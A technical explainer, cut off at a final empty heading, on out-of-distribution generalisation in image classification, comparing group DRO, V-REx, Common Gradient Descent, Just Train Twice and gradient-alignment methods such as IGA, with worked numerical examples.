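# Gradient alignment and group distributionally robust optimisation for out-of-distribution generalisation in image classification

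## Domains, groups and the ways test images can differ from training images

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to predict well on data whose distribution differs from that of its training data. An image classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, and its accuracy often drops when the pictures come from a new hospital, a new camera or a new style of drawing. Two families of training methods aim to limit this drop. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss on the group of training images where the model's loss is highest. Gradient alignment favours models for which training on different sources of data would change the parameters in similar directions.

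Cows in unusual places are a standard example of how test images can differ from training images. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the labels that a commercial tagging service gave three photographs of cows. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels covered the water, the beach and the absence of people, but no animal. The third photograph, also taken at the seaside, was labelled "mammal" but not "cow". These photographs show that the service can fail this way, but not how often. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (Shi, Seely and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example, in which a classifier can do well at telling cows from camels in nature photographs by treating grass as a sign of cows and desert as a sign of camels. The classifier becomes useless when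 the animals are in a zoo.

Suppose that half of the training photographs have grass backgrounds and half have sand, and that 95% of the grass photographs show cows and 95% of the sand photographs show camels.

### Ordinary training

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its label and $\theta$ is the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss $\ell(\theta;(x,y))$ measures how wrong the network is on one image. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the true label. Cross-entropy is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

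A domain is a source of data with its own distribution. In symbols, domain $d$ has a distribution $P_d$ over pairs $(x,y)$, and the model's expected loss there is

$$L_d(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_d}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big].$$

Beery and colleagues work with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. They treat each location as a domain because it has its own vegetation, species frequencies, weather, clutter and camera angle, and because its background hardly changes between pictures.

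Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the technical name for ordinary training. It picks the parameters with the lowest average loss over all $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{ERM}}=\arg\min_\theta \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))=\arg\min_\theta\sum_d \frac{n_d}{n}\,\hat L_d(\theta),$$

where $n_d$ is the number of images from domain $d$ and $\hat L_d$ is their average loss. A domain therefore counts in proportion to its size. Not every implementation keeps to this. In DomainBed, the testbed that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, each update draws one small batch from every training domain, which gives small domains more than their share of the weight.

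Training lowers the loss using its gradient, the vector of partial derivatives with respect to the parameters. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss grows fastest, so each update takes a small step in the opposite direction, $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\nabla\hat L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, ERM steps against $\sum_d (n_d/n)\,G_d$, where $G_d$ is the average gradient of domain $d$. Such a step can lower the average loss while raising the loss of one domain. For example, if two domains of equal size share a single parameter, with $G_1=3$ and $G_2=-1$, the average gradient is 1. A small step then lowers the loss of the first domain by about $3\eta$ and raises that of the second by about $\eta$, so the average loss falls by about $\eta$.

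### Why the average loss favours the background

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not in every test distribution. In images of cows, grass is a spurious feature and the shape of the animal is an invariant one. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) expresses this distinction as conditional independence, meaning that the subpopulation gives no further information about the label once the invariant features are known, but does when only the spurious features are known. It is not possible to tell the two kinds of feature apart from the images alone, because both predict the label in training. Spurious features are also often simpler to learn.

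Sometimes the spurious feature is the better predictor. Shi and colleagues built a toy dataset that shows this and is simple enough to check by hand. Each example has four binary features and a label of 0 or 1.

- Half of the examples have all four features off and the label 0.
- Another 40% have the label 1. The first feature is on, together with one other, and that other feature changes with the domain: the second feature in one training domain, the third in the other, the fourth in the test domain.
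- In the remaining 10% only the first feature is on, and the label is 1 in three cases out of ten.

A rule that uses the first feature is right on 50 + 40 + 3 = 93% of the examples in every domain. A rule that predicts 1 whenever the second or third feature is on is right on 50 + 40 + 7 = 97% in both training domains, but on only 50 + 7 = 57% in the test domain, where those two features are always off. A linear model trained by ERM put most of its weight on the second and third features and had exactly the same accuracies as the second rule. More data from the same two domains would not have helped, because the calculation uses the true proportions and so has no sampling error.

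The rarity of some groups adds to the problem. In the invented photographs, cows on sand make up 2.5% of the training set and cows on grass 47.5%. Lowering the mean loss on cows on sand by 1 therefore reduces the overall average by 0.025, the same as lowering the mean loss on cows on grass by about 0.053. A classifier that uses only the background is already right on 95% of the training images, so learning what a cow looks like can reduce the average loss only a little further, although a large network may learn both the background and the animal.

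ERM assumes that test images come from the same mixture as the training images. If they did, the background would be legitimate evidence for the label, so using it is not a defect of ERM under that assumption.

### New domains and new proportions

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, write the training data and the test data as two mixtures of one list of domains:

$$P^{\mathrm{train}}=\sum_d q_d^{\mathrm{train}}P_d,\qquad P^{\mathrm{test}}=\sum_d q_d^{\mathrm{test}}P_d.$$

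In domain generalisation, the training and test mixtures share no domains. For example, a model might train on tissue slides from some hospitals and then look for tumours in slides from another, or train on images from some camera traps and then identify animals at new ones. The usual aim is a low average error on the test distribution. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training and only the weights change. The usual aim is then a low error on the worst test domain, since nobody knows which domain will be most common in use.

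There is no sharp boundary between test domains that are new and those that appear in training. A test domain may occur in training so rarely that it might as well be absent. Some datasets also mix the two cases on purpose. For example, Koh and colleagues include satellite images in which the test years are new but the regions also appear in training. Terms vary too, and Shi and colleagues call both cases "domain generalisation".

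For subpopulation shift, it is often natural to divide the data more finely than by domain. A group is a labelled subset of the training data whose loss is tracked separately. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) form one group for each combination of a label and a spurious attribute, so cows and camels on grass and sand make four groups. Their Waterbirds dataset has the same structure, with photographs of waterbirds and landbirds placed on water or land backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

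Domain generalisation is harder than domain adaptation, in which training can use data from the target domain (Wang, Lan and colleagues, *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, 2021). In domain generalisation, no data from the test domain is available, so success depends on the assumption that something stays the same between the training domains and the new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that nobody can test this assumption in advance and that each algorithm makes a different one.

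### New kinds of image and changed relations

A second way of sorting shifts ignores where the images came from and considers what happens to the features. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, assume that some features of an image determine its label and that the rest, which they denote by $z$, do not. Let $p$ be the training distribution and $q$ the test distribution. The values of $z$ that occur in only one of the two form a set $\mathcal S$, and the values that occur in both form a set $\mathcal T$. The two kinds of shift are then

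$$D_{\mathrm{div}}=\tfrac12\int_{\mathcal S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,\qquad D_{\mathrm{cor}}=\tfrac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

Diversity shift, $D_{\mathrm{div}}$, measures the extent to which new kinds of image appear at test time or old ones disappear. Correlation shift, $D_{\mathrm{cor}}$, measures how much the relation between familiar features and the label has changed. Both lie between 0 and 1. The square root in $D_{\mathrm{cor}}$ keeps features that are rare in either distribution from dominating the sum.

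In this example, the background is the only such feature in the invented photographs, and cows and camels are equally common in both training and test pictures. If all test pictures come from beaches, and beach counts as a different background from desert sand, then the two sets share no backgrounds, so $D_{\mathrm{div}}=\tfrac12(0.5+0.5+1)=1$ and $D_{\mathrm{cor}}=0$. If the test pictures instead come from an animal park where half the enclosures have grass, half have sand, and both animals are equally common on each, then both sets contain the same backgrounds and $D_{\mathrm{div}}=0$. The share of cows on grass falls from 95% to 50%, with a matching change on sand, so $D_{\mathrm{cor}}=0.45$.

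Among real datasets, PACS shows diversity shift. It contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same object classes, so a model trained on the first three and tested on sketches faces a style absent from its training data. Colored MNIST shows correlation shift. Its handwritten digits are coloured red or green, and colour is strongly correlated with the label, but the correlation reverses between environments.

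Real datasets do not come with a list of their features, so Ye and colleagues estimate the two quantities by training a network to tell training images from test images and checking which of its learned features occur in both sets. In most of the datasets they measured, one of the two kinds of shift dominated. The division into $\mathcal S$ and $\mathcal T$ depends on the threshold for "close to zero" and on which features the network happened to learn, so the estimates are more useful for sorting datasets than as exact measurements. The two terms are still in use. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) applies them to tabular data and describes diversity shift as a generalisation of the older notion of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of labels given the inputs does not.

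The same dataset can fit either description, depending on what the person preparing the data chose to label. Colored MNIST is a case of domain generalisation if its environments are treated as domains, because the test environment is absent from training. It is a case of subpopulation shift if the groups are combinations of label and colour, because all four combinations occur in training and only their proportions change. The choice of labels also determines what information a training method can use.

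### Testing on a hidden domain

Researchers usually measure domain generalisation by holding out one domain at a time. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017) introduced PACS for this purpose, and the version in DomainBed has 9,991 images in seven classes. In one training run, a model learns from art paintings, cartoons and photographs, and its score is its accuracy on sketches. Three more runs each hold out one of the other domains, and the headline figure is the mean of the four accuracies.

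This procedure, leave-one-domain-out testing, keeps the hidden images out of training. Researchers can still choose the settings that happen to work best on those images, which is why rules for model selection matter so much in this field. Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, despite its name, is one of those rules and not the test itself. The mean accuracy can also hide differences between domains, since accuracies of 97, 88, 80 and 75% average to 85%, as do four accuracies of 85%. Four styles are also a small sample from which to predict performance on a fifth. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz question the task itself, because anyone who really needed to classify cartoons could collect and label a few.

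### Average and worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where it does worst. Suppose a classifier faces 2,000 new photographs in the same proportions as the training set:

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 950 | 920 | 96.8% |
| Camels on sand | 950 | 915 | 96.3% |
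| Camels on grass | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Cows on sand | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| All images | 2,000 | 1,900 | 95% |

The average accuracy is 95%, but the worst-group accuracy is 50%, which is chance level for two animals. Raising the accuracy on cows on sand from 50% to 90% would add one percentage point to the average. A classifier that used only the background would also score 95% on this test set, but 0% on both rare groups. In the animal park, where the four groups are equally common, the average accuracy of the classifier in the table would drop to about 81%, even though its accuracy within each group would stay the same.

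Worst-group accuracy is noisier than average accuracy. With 50 images in the worst group, the standard error of an accuracy of 50% is about seven percentage points, compared with half a point for the average over all 2,000 images. Worst-group accuracy also covers only the groups that somebody thought to label.

Group DRO replaces the average loss in ERM with the largest of the groups' average losses, so a gain on common images does not lower the objective while a rare group has the highest loss. Gradient alignment keeps the average loss but also favours parameters or updates for which the domains' gradients agree, so a step that helps one domain tends to help the others.

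## Minimising the loss of the worst-performing group

Group DRO belongs to a wider class of methods, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). A DRO method starts with a set $\mathcal Q$ of distributions that might occur at test time and looks for the parameters with the lowest loss on the worst distribution in that set:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big].$$

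The choice of $\mathcal Q$ holds the method's assumptions about the shift. A very large set, such as every distribution within some distance of the training data, covers many shifts, but the worst member may be one that would never occur in practice. Sagawa and colleagues therefore use a smaller set, which contains all mixtures of the $m$ training groups:

$$\mathcal Q=\Big\{\sum_{g=1}^{m}q_gP_g:\ q_g\ge 0,\ \sum_g q_g=1\Big\}.$$

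This set covers every subpopulation shift among those groups, but no change within a group.

There are infinitely many mixtures, but the worst one is always a single group. The loss on a mixture is $\sum_g q_gL_g(\theta)$, a weighted average of the groups' losses. A weighted average can never be larger than its largest member, and it equals that member when all the weight is on it. For example, if three groups have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5, an equal mixture has a loss of 0.73, and no mixture has a loss above 1.5. The problem therefore becomes

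$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{DRO}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \hat L_g(\theta),$$

where $\hat L_g$ is the average training loss of group $g$. Training requires a group label for every image. The network never receives that label as an input, so it can classify test images without one.

### The training algorithm

Computing every group's full loss before each update would be slow on a large dataset. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a weight $q_g$ for each group and treat training as a game between the weights and the parameters:

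$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_g q_gL_g(\theta).$$

All groups start with the same weight. Each update then has four steps:

1. Choose a group $g$ at random, with equal probability for each group, and draw a training image from it.
2. Compute the loss $\ell$ on that image and multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is the step size for the weights.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
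4. Update the parameters by $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell$, where $\eta_\theta$ is the step size for the parameters.

In practice, each update uses a small batch of images. Suppose a batch contains images from three groups with equal starting weights, the step size $\eta_q$ is 1, and the groups' average losses are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5. The multipliers are $e^{0.2}\approx1.22$, $e^{0.5}\approx1.65$ and $e^{1.5}\approx4.48$. Dividing each by their sum, 7.35, gives weights of about 0.17, 0.22 and 0.61. If $G_g$ is the average gradient of group $g$, the update moves the network's parameters in the direction opposite to $0.17\,G_1+0.22\,G_2+0.61\,G_3$.

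If the losses stayed the same, a second update would change the weights to about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.83. The weights change much more slowly with a smaller step size. With $\eta_q=0.01$, the first update gives 0.332, 0.333 and 0.336, and the weights take a hundred updates to reach 0.17, 0.22 and 0.61. Each weight depends on the sum of the group's past losses, so a group that has had a high loss for a long time keeps a high weight for a while after its loss falls.

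An earlier algorithm trained only on the group with the highest average loss at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings, so they change the groups' weights gradually. Their version takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization over Decentralized Networks* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives algorithms for a version of this game in which each computer in a network is a group with its own data. In one design, a central server stores only the group weights. Each computer sends the server one loss per round and exchanges the much larger gradient information with its neighbours. The convergence guarantees, like those of Sagawa and colleagues, assume that the loss is convex in the parameters (a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph), which is not true of deep networks.

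### How group DRO differs from fixed weights

A simpler way to help rare groups is to choose the weights once, before training, usually by weighting each image by the inverse of its group's share of the data. In the cow and camel photographs, an image of a cow on sand would count 19 times as much as one of a cow on grass. Each group would then have the same total weight, but their losses could still differ widely because some groups are harder to learn.

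Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, and two groups have the convex losses $L_1=\theta^2$ and $L_2=4(\theta-1)^2$. Training with equal weights settles at $\theta=0.8$, where the losses are 0.64 and 0.16. Group DRO settles at $\theta=2/3$, where both losses are about 0.44. Fixed weights of 2/3 and 1/3 would give the same solution as group DRO, but these weights depend on the shapes of the two losses, not on the sizes of the groups.

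Sagawa and colleagues prove that the group DRO solution also minimises the average loss under some fixed mixture of the groups when the losses are convex and the sets of possible parameters and distributions are convex, closed and bounded. However, finding that mixture is as hard as solving group DRO itself.

For non-convex losses, there may be no suitable weights at all. Sagawa and colleagues show this with two data points and one parameter between 0 and 1. The group DRO solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to a solution with a worst loss of 1.0. The following losses have this pattern:

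| Parameter value | Loss on point 1 | Loss on point 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta_1$ | 0 | 1 |
| $\theta^*$ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $\theta_2$ | 1 | 0 |

If the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ sum to 1, the weighted loss is $w_2$ at $\theta_1$, $w_1$ at $\theta_2$ and 0.6 at $\theta^*$. The smaller of $w_1$ and $w_2$ is at most 0.5, so $\theta^*$ never has the lowest weighted loss. This could not happen with convex losses, because both losses would be at most 0.5 halfway between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$.

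Sagawa and colleagues found that fixed weights came close to group DRO on Waterbirds and on the face dataset CelebA, but not on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was 66.4% with ERM, 64.8% with fixed weights and 77.7% with group DRO. They suggest that the fixed weights put too much emphasis on the rarest group at the expense of the others.

### The adjustment for group size

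The objective uses training losses, but the aim is a low loss on new images. The gap between training loss and loss on new images is usually larger for small groups, because a network can memorise a few dozen images more easily than several thousand. One model trained on Waterbirds was 15.4 percentage points less accurate on test images than on training images in the smallest group, but only 1.0 point less accurate in the largest.

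Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding an estimate of the gap to each group's loss:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{adj}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \max_g\left\{\hat L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}.$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$, and $C$ is a constant chosen with validation data. With $C=2$, the adjustment adds about 0.27 to the loss of the smallest Waterbirds group, which has 56 images, and 0.03 to the loss of the largest, which has about 3,500. If the smallest group's training loss were 0.15 and the largest group's were 0.30, the adjusted losses would be 0.42 and 0.33, so training would concentrate on the smallest group even though its unadjusted loss is lower.

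The same adjustment would have no effect on ERM, because adding constants to an average does not change where its minimum lies. In group DRO it can change which group has the highest loss. If $C$ is too large, accuracy rises on the small groups but falls on the large ones. This happened in the Waterbirds experiments with $C=4$, while $C=2$ gave balanced accuracies across the groups. The adjustment also cannot replace regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly, because group DRO has little left to correct once every group's training loss is near zero.

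### The choice of groups

Group DRO can only protect against shifts that its groups capture. Groups defined by both class and attribute show which feature is spurious. For instance, a classifier that uses only the background misclassifies every cow on sand, so this group has a very high loss and receives most of the weight. Using whole domains as groups does not provide this information, because each domain may contain the same misleading pattern.

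Colored MNIST shows how much the choice of groups matters. In its usual form, colour agrees with the label for 80% of the digits in one training domain and 90% in the other, but for only 10% in the test domain. A classifier that uses only colour is therefore at least 80% accurate in both training domains, while one that uses only shape can reach at most 75%. If the groups are the two training domains, the colour classifier has the better worst-group accuracy, so group DRO does not discourage its use. If the groups are the four combinations of label and colour, the colour classifier scores 0% on two of them, while the shape classifier can reach 75% on all four.

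The measured results agree with this calculation. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) used whole domains as groups and reports a test accuracy of 22.3% with group DRO and 17.1% with ERM. *Focus on the Common Good* (Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi, 2021) used combinations of label and colour as groups, on another version of the dataset in which the largest group was 1,000 times the size of the smallest. Worst-group accuracy was 0% with ERM and 48.5% with group DRO, although the standard deviation between runs was 11.5 points.

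Whole domains are still reasonable groups when the proportion of images from each domain is expected to change. Domain labels are also easier to obtain, since datasets often record an image's source but not its spurious attributes.

The attribute labels do not have to be exact. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and gender is the spurious attribute. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a label for wearing lipstick and added four attributes that were not spurious, giving 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups fell from 86.7% to 78.9%, still far above ERM's 37.8%. Lipstick is closely related to gender, so this result does not show what would happen if none of the chosen attributes were related to the spurious one.

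### V-REx: extrapolating beyond mixtures

No mixture of the two Colored MNIST training domains resembles the test domain, because in any mixture colour still agrees with the label for 80 to 90% of the digits. Krueger and colleagues go beyond mixtures by allowing negative weights. Their minimax version, MM-REx, requires the weights to add up to 1 but lets each fall to a limit $\lambda_{\min}$ below zero:

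$$\max_{\sum_d\lambda_d=1,\ \lambda_d\ge\lambda_{\min}}\ \sum_d\lambda_dL_d(\theta).$$

Setting $\lambda_{\min}=0$ gives group DRO with domains as groups. With $\lambda_{\min}=-1$ and losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5, the weights that maximise the weighted loss are −1, −1 and 3, so the objective is 3.8. For Colored MNIST, weights of 8 on the 80% domain and −7 on the 90% domain reproduce the test domain exactly, since $8\times0.8-7\times0.9=0.1$. Other negative weights may give some images a negative probability, in which case the result is not a valid probability distribution.

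Krueger and colleagues found a second version simpler, more stable and more effective. This method, V-REx, adds the variance of the domains' losses to their sum:

$$\sum_{d=1}^{m}L_d(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(L_1(\theta),\dots,L_m(\theta)\big).$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. V-REx has no explicit negative weights, but they appear in its gradient. If $\bar L$ is the mean of the losses, the gradient of domain $d$ has the weight

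$$1+\frac{2\beta}{m}\,(L_d-\bar L),$$

which is negative when the domain's loss is far enough below the mean. With $\beta=10$ and the same three losses, the weights are about −2.6, −0.6 and 6.1. Training then tends to raise the losses of the two easier domains while lowering that of the hardest.

V-REx may therefore select a model that is worse on every training domain. Suppose one model has losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and another has a loss of 0.9 on all three. ERM and group DRO both select the first model, but V-REx selects the second when $\beta$ is above 20. This choice makes sense if the differences between domains come from a spurious feature whose effect could be much stronger at test time. On Colored MNIST, for example, a classifier that uses colour has different losses in the two training domains, so V-REx penalises it.

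Equalising losses across domains makes less sense when one domain is noisier than the others. Blurred photographs or wrong labels can unavoidably raise a domain's loss, and a model can then equalise the losses only by doing worse on the cleaner domains. Krueger and colleagues recognise this limitation, and V-REx performed poorly in their simulations with unequal noise.

Their theoretical result also depends on constant noise. In a linear causal model, equal losses force the predictor to use the true causes of the label if the training domains include three different interventions on every input variable. An image has thousands of pixels and most benchmarks have only a few training domains, so the theorem supports the idea behind the penalty but does not cover its use on images. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) also considered the theoretical case for V-REx incomplete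 and proposed a slightly different penalty.

V-REx reached a test accuracy of 68.7% on Colored MNIST with settings that Krueger and colleagues tuned on the test domain. When they chose the settings using only held-out data from the training domains, V-REx averaged 52.1% over the three domains and ERM 52.0%. The 68.7% result therefore shows that the penalty can remove the colour feature with the right settings, but not that a user could find those settings without test data.

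### Common Gradient Descent: groups that affect one another

Group DRO looks at each group's loss separately and ignores how a step for one group changes the others. Piratla and colleagues instead choose the group whose step reduces the total loss most. A small step of size $\eta$ on group $j$ changes the total to approximately

$$\sum_iL_i(\theta-\eta G_j)\approx\sum_iL_i(\theta)-\eta\sum_iG_i\cdot G_j.$$

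The best group is therefore the group $j$ with the largest $\sum_iG_i\cdot G_j$. Each term $G_i\cdot G_j$, called a gradient inner product, is the dot product of the average gradients of groups $i$ and $j$. It is positive when a small step that helps one group also helps the other.

In the earlier example with one shared parameter, $G_1=3$ and $G_2=-1$, the sum is $9-3=6$ for group 1 and $1-3=-2$ for group 2. If group 2 has the higher loss, training on it alone would increase the total loss, while Common Gradient Descent would favour group 1.

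The method uses gradual weights, as group DRO does. Because gradients can differ greatly in length, Piratla and colleagues replace each length with the square root of the group's loss and keep only the angle between the gradients:

$$q_i\leftarrow\frac{q_i\exp\!\big(\eta_q\sum_j\sqrt{L_iL_j}\,\cos(G_i,G_j)\big)}{\sum_s q_s\exp\!\big(\eta_q\sum_j\sqrt{L_sL_j}\,\cos(G_s,G_j)\big)}.$$

If the cosines between the gradients of different groups are all zero, the rule becomes the weight update of group DRO. Suppose instead that the gradients of the groups with losses of 0.2 and 0.5 have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, and that each has a cosine of −0.5 with the gradient of the group whose loss is 1.5. With $\eta_q=1$ and equal starting weights, the new weights are about 0.25, 0.29 and 0.46. The hardest group still has the most weight, but less than the 0.61 it would have in group DRO.

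Piratla and colleagues built three small datasets, each with three groups, to show when this helps. They used linear classifiers, and the losses below are averages over six runs.

| Dataset | Where group DRO put its weight | Worst-group test loss, group DRO | Worst-group test loss, Common Gradient Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group has 20% of its labels flipped | The noisy group | 0.35 | 0.25 |
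| The correct boundary turns by 30 degrees from group to group | The two outer groups, one with only two examples | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| A spurious feature agrees with the label in one group and contradicts it in another | The two groups with the strong spurious feature | 0.70 | 0.43 |

The case with flipped labels shows a general weakness of group DRO. A linear classifier cannot fit random errors, so the noisy group's loss stays high and the group keeps nearly all the weight, even though further training on it does not improve the model. In versions of the three tests with handwritten digits and a deep network, Common Gradient Descent improved worst-group accuracy by 1.4 to 4.4 percentage points. Piratla and colleagues designed these tests around weaknesses of group DRO, so the results do not show how common such weaknesses are in real data.

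The convergence proof for Common Gradient Descent shows that training approaches a point where the groups' average loss, weighted equally across groups, has a gradient close to zero. The proof does not bound the loss of the worst-performing group.

### Just Train Twice: training without group labels

Labelling the background of every training image may be too expensive. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the mistakes of an ordinary model to find the images that need more weight. The method trains one model with ERM for a limited time and collects the training images that this model misclassifies. It then trains a final model on a dataset in which each of those images appears $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}$ times and every other image once.

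If a sample of 1,000 cow and camel photographs has 475 in each common group and 25 in each rare one, a first model that uses only the background will misclassify exactly the 50 images in the rare groups. With $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}=19$, each rare group then counts as 475 images, so all four groups have equal weight without background labels. The weights do not change during the second stage, so this is a form of fixed reweighting and gives no guarantee for the worst group.

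The method relies on the first model learning the spurious feature and making most of its mistakes on the rare groups. If it trains for too long, it may fit every image and leave no mistakes to collect. If it trains too briefly, many of its mistakes may come from the common groups. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) points out that the length of the first stage needs tuning for this reason. Mislabelled images are another problem, because they are likely to be among the mistakes and so receive extra weight.

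Liu and colleagues tested the method on two image datasets and two text datasets. On average, worst-group accuracy was 16.2 percentage points higher than with ERM, which closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. Average accuracy was 4.2 points lower. The method greatly reduces the need for group labels but still requires them for a small validation set, which Liu and colleagues used to choose the length of the first stage and $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}$. They found these labels essential for tuning.

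They also compared Just Train Twice with CVaR DRO, an older approach that minimises the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of training examples with the highest losses. When $\alpha$ is close to the share of the smallest group, about 1.2% in Waterbirds, this average is an upper limit on the worst group's loss. Unlike Just Train Twice, which selects examples once, CVaR DRO reselects them throughout training. Just Train Twice had substantially better worst-group accuracy on the datasets tested.

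### Learning the strength of the weighting from validation data

Group DRO puts all its emphasis on the worst group, and equal weighting puts none there. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, use an objective that covers the range between them:

$$\max_q\left\{\sum_gq_g\hat L_g(\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_g\Big(q_g-\frac1m\Big)^2\right\}.$$

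The constant $\gamma$ controls how far the weights can move from being equal. With losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5, the best weights are about 0.28, 0.31 and 0.41 when $\gamma=10$, and 0.07, 0.22 and 0.72 when $\gamma=2$. At $\gamma=1$, all the weight is on the worst group.

Researchers usually choose such a constant by training a separate model for each candidate value and comparing the models on validation data. Shen and colleagues instead learn it during training by solving two linked optimisation problems. The inner problem fits the network's final linear layer to the training data with the weighted objective above. The outer problem adjusts $\gamma$ and the rest of the network to reduce the worst group's loss on the validation data. The validation data therefore determine how strongly training reacts to differences between groups, but do not set the group weights directly.

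The same framework can learn other settings. One version protects against shifts within groups by training on small, unfavourable changes to the network's internal representation of each image. It learns how large these changes should be for each group. Another version handles missing group labels by using a second network to estimate which group each image belongs to.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on datasets with an additional shift inside the rare group. In their version of CelebA, blond men wore no glasses in the training and validation images but all wore them in the test images. Worst-group accuracy was 59.2% with group DRO, 77.0% with the basic bilevel method and 82.8% with learned changes for each group. A conventional search over a single size for the changes gave 82.5%, so learning the sizes did not measurably improve accuracy over three runs, though it saved computation.

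The comparison between group DRO and the bilevel method is not entirely even, because the bilevel method trains most of the network on validation images instead of using them only to choose settings. In the version of Colored MNIST used for the comparison, the validation images contained the same rotated digits as the test images, which makes that dataset a weaker test of unforeseen shifts. The bilevel method's advantage there was small, at 74.2% compared with 71.3% for group DRO.

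## Aligning the average gradients of different domains

Common Gradient Descent compares the groups' gradients to decide how much weight each group should have. Gradient alignment compares the gradients of whole domains and looks for parameters, or directions of movement, that suit all of them. The methods differ mainly in how they measure agreement, and a network with two parameters is enough to show the differences. Suppose its two training domains have the average gradients

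$$G_1=(1,2),\qquad G_2=(1,-1).$$

The gradients agree on the first parameter and conflict on the second.

- ERM steps against the average gradient, (1, 0.5). With a small step size $\eta$, this lowers the loss of domain 1 by about $2\eta$ and that of domain 2 by about $0.5\eta$.
- The gradient inner product is $1\times1+2\times(-1)=-1$. It is negative, so a step on either domain alone would raise the other's loss, here by about $\eta$.
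- The squared distance between the gradients is $0^2+3^2=9$.
- A sign mask keeps the coordinates on which the gradients have the same sign and sets the others to zero. It changes the average gradient to (1, 0), and the step then lowers both losses by about $\eta$. The two losses together fall by $2\eta$ instead of $2.5\eta$, but they fall equally.

The distance and the inner product are related by

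$$\|G_1-G_2\|^2=\|G_1\|^2+\|G_2\|^2-2\,G_1\cdot G_2,$$

which gives $5+2+2=9$ in this example. The distance can therefore shrink either because the gradients turn towards each other or because they become shorter. This matters because every gradient becomes shorter as a model fits its training data.

### IGA: penalising the spread of the gradients

*When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (Koyama and Yamaguchi, 2020) introduced inter-environment gradient alignment (IGA), where "environment" means domain. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) gives its objective as

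$$\sum_{d=1}^{m}L_d(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathrm{trace}\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\nabla L_1(\theta),\dots,\nabla L_m(\theta)\big).$$

The penalty is the variance of the partial derivatives across domains, summed over all parameters. In the two-parameter example, the variance is 0 for the first parameter and 2.25 for the second, so the penalty is 2.25. With two domains, the penalty equals a quarter of the squared distance between their average gradients. IGA is similar to V-REx, which penalises the variance of the domains' losses instead of their gradients. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

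The aim is a predictor that keeps as much information about the label as possible while using only features that stay the same across domains. Koyama and Yamaguchi give a condition, controllability, under which finding the best predictor for unseen domains becomes a matter of finding an invariant one. In practice, IGA relies on invariant features producing equal gradients in all domains and spurious features producing unequal ones.

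The penalty is computed from gradients, so minimising it requires second derivatives. For two domains, the gradient of the squared distance is $2(H_1-H_2)(G_1-G_2)$, where $H_d$ is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the loss on domain $d$. Software can compute this product without storing the Hessians, but each update still takes more time and memory than an ERM update.

Shi and colleagues object that IGA is identical to ERM whenever the ERM solution is optimal on every training domain. All the domain gradients are then zero, so their variance is too. IGA therefore does not penalise a model that has fitted a spurious feature perfectly in each domain.

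### Inter-domain gradient matching

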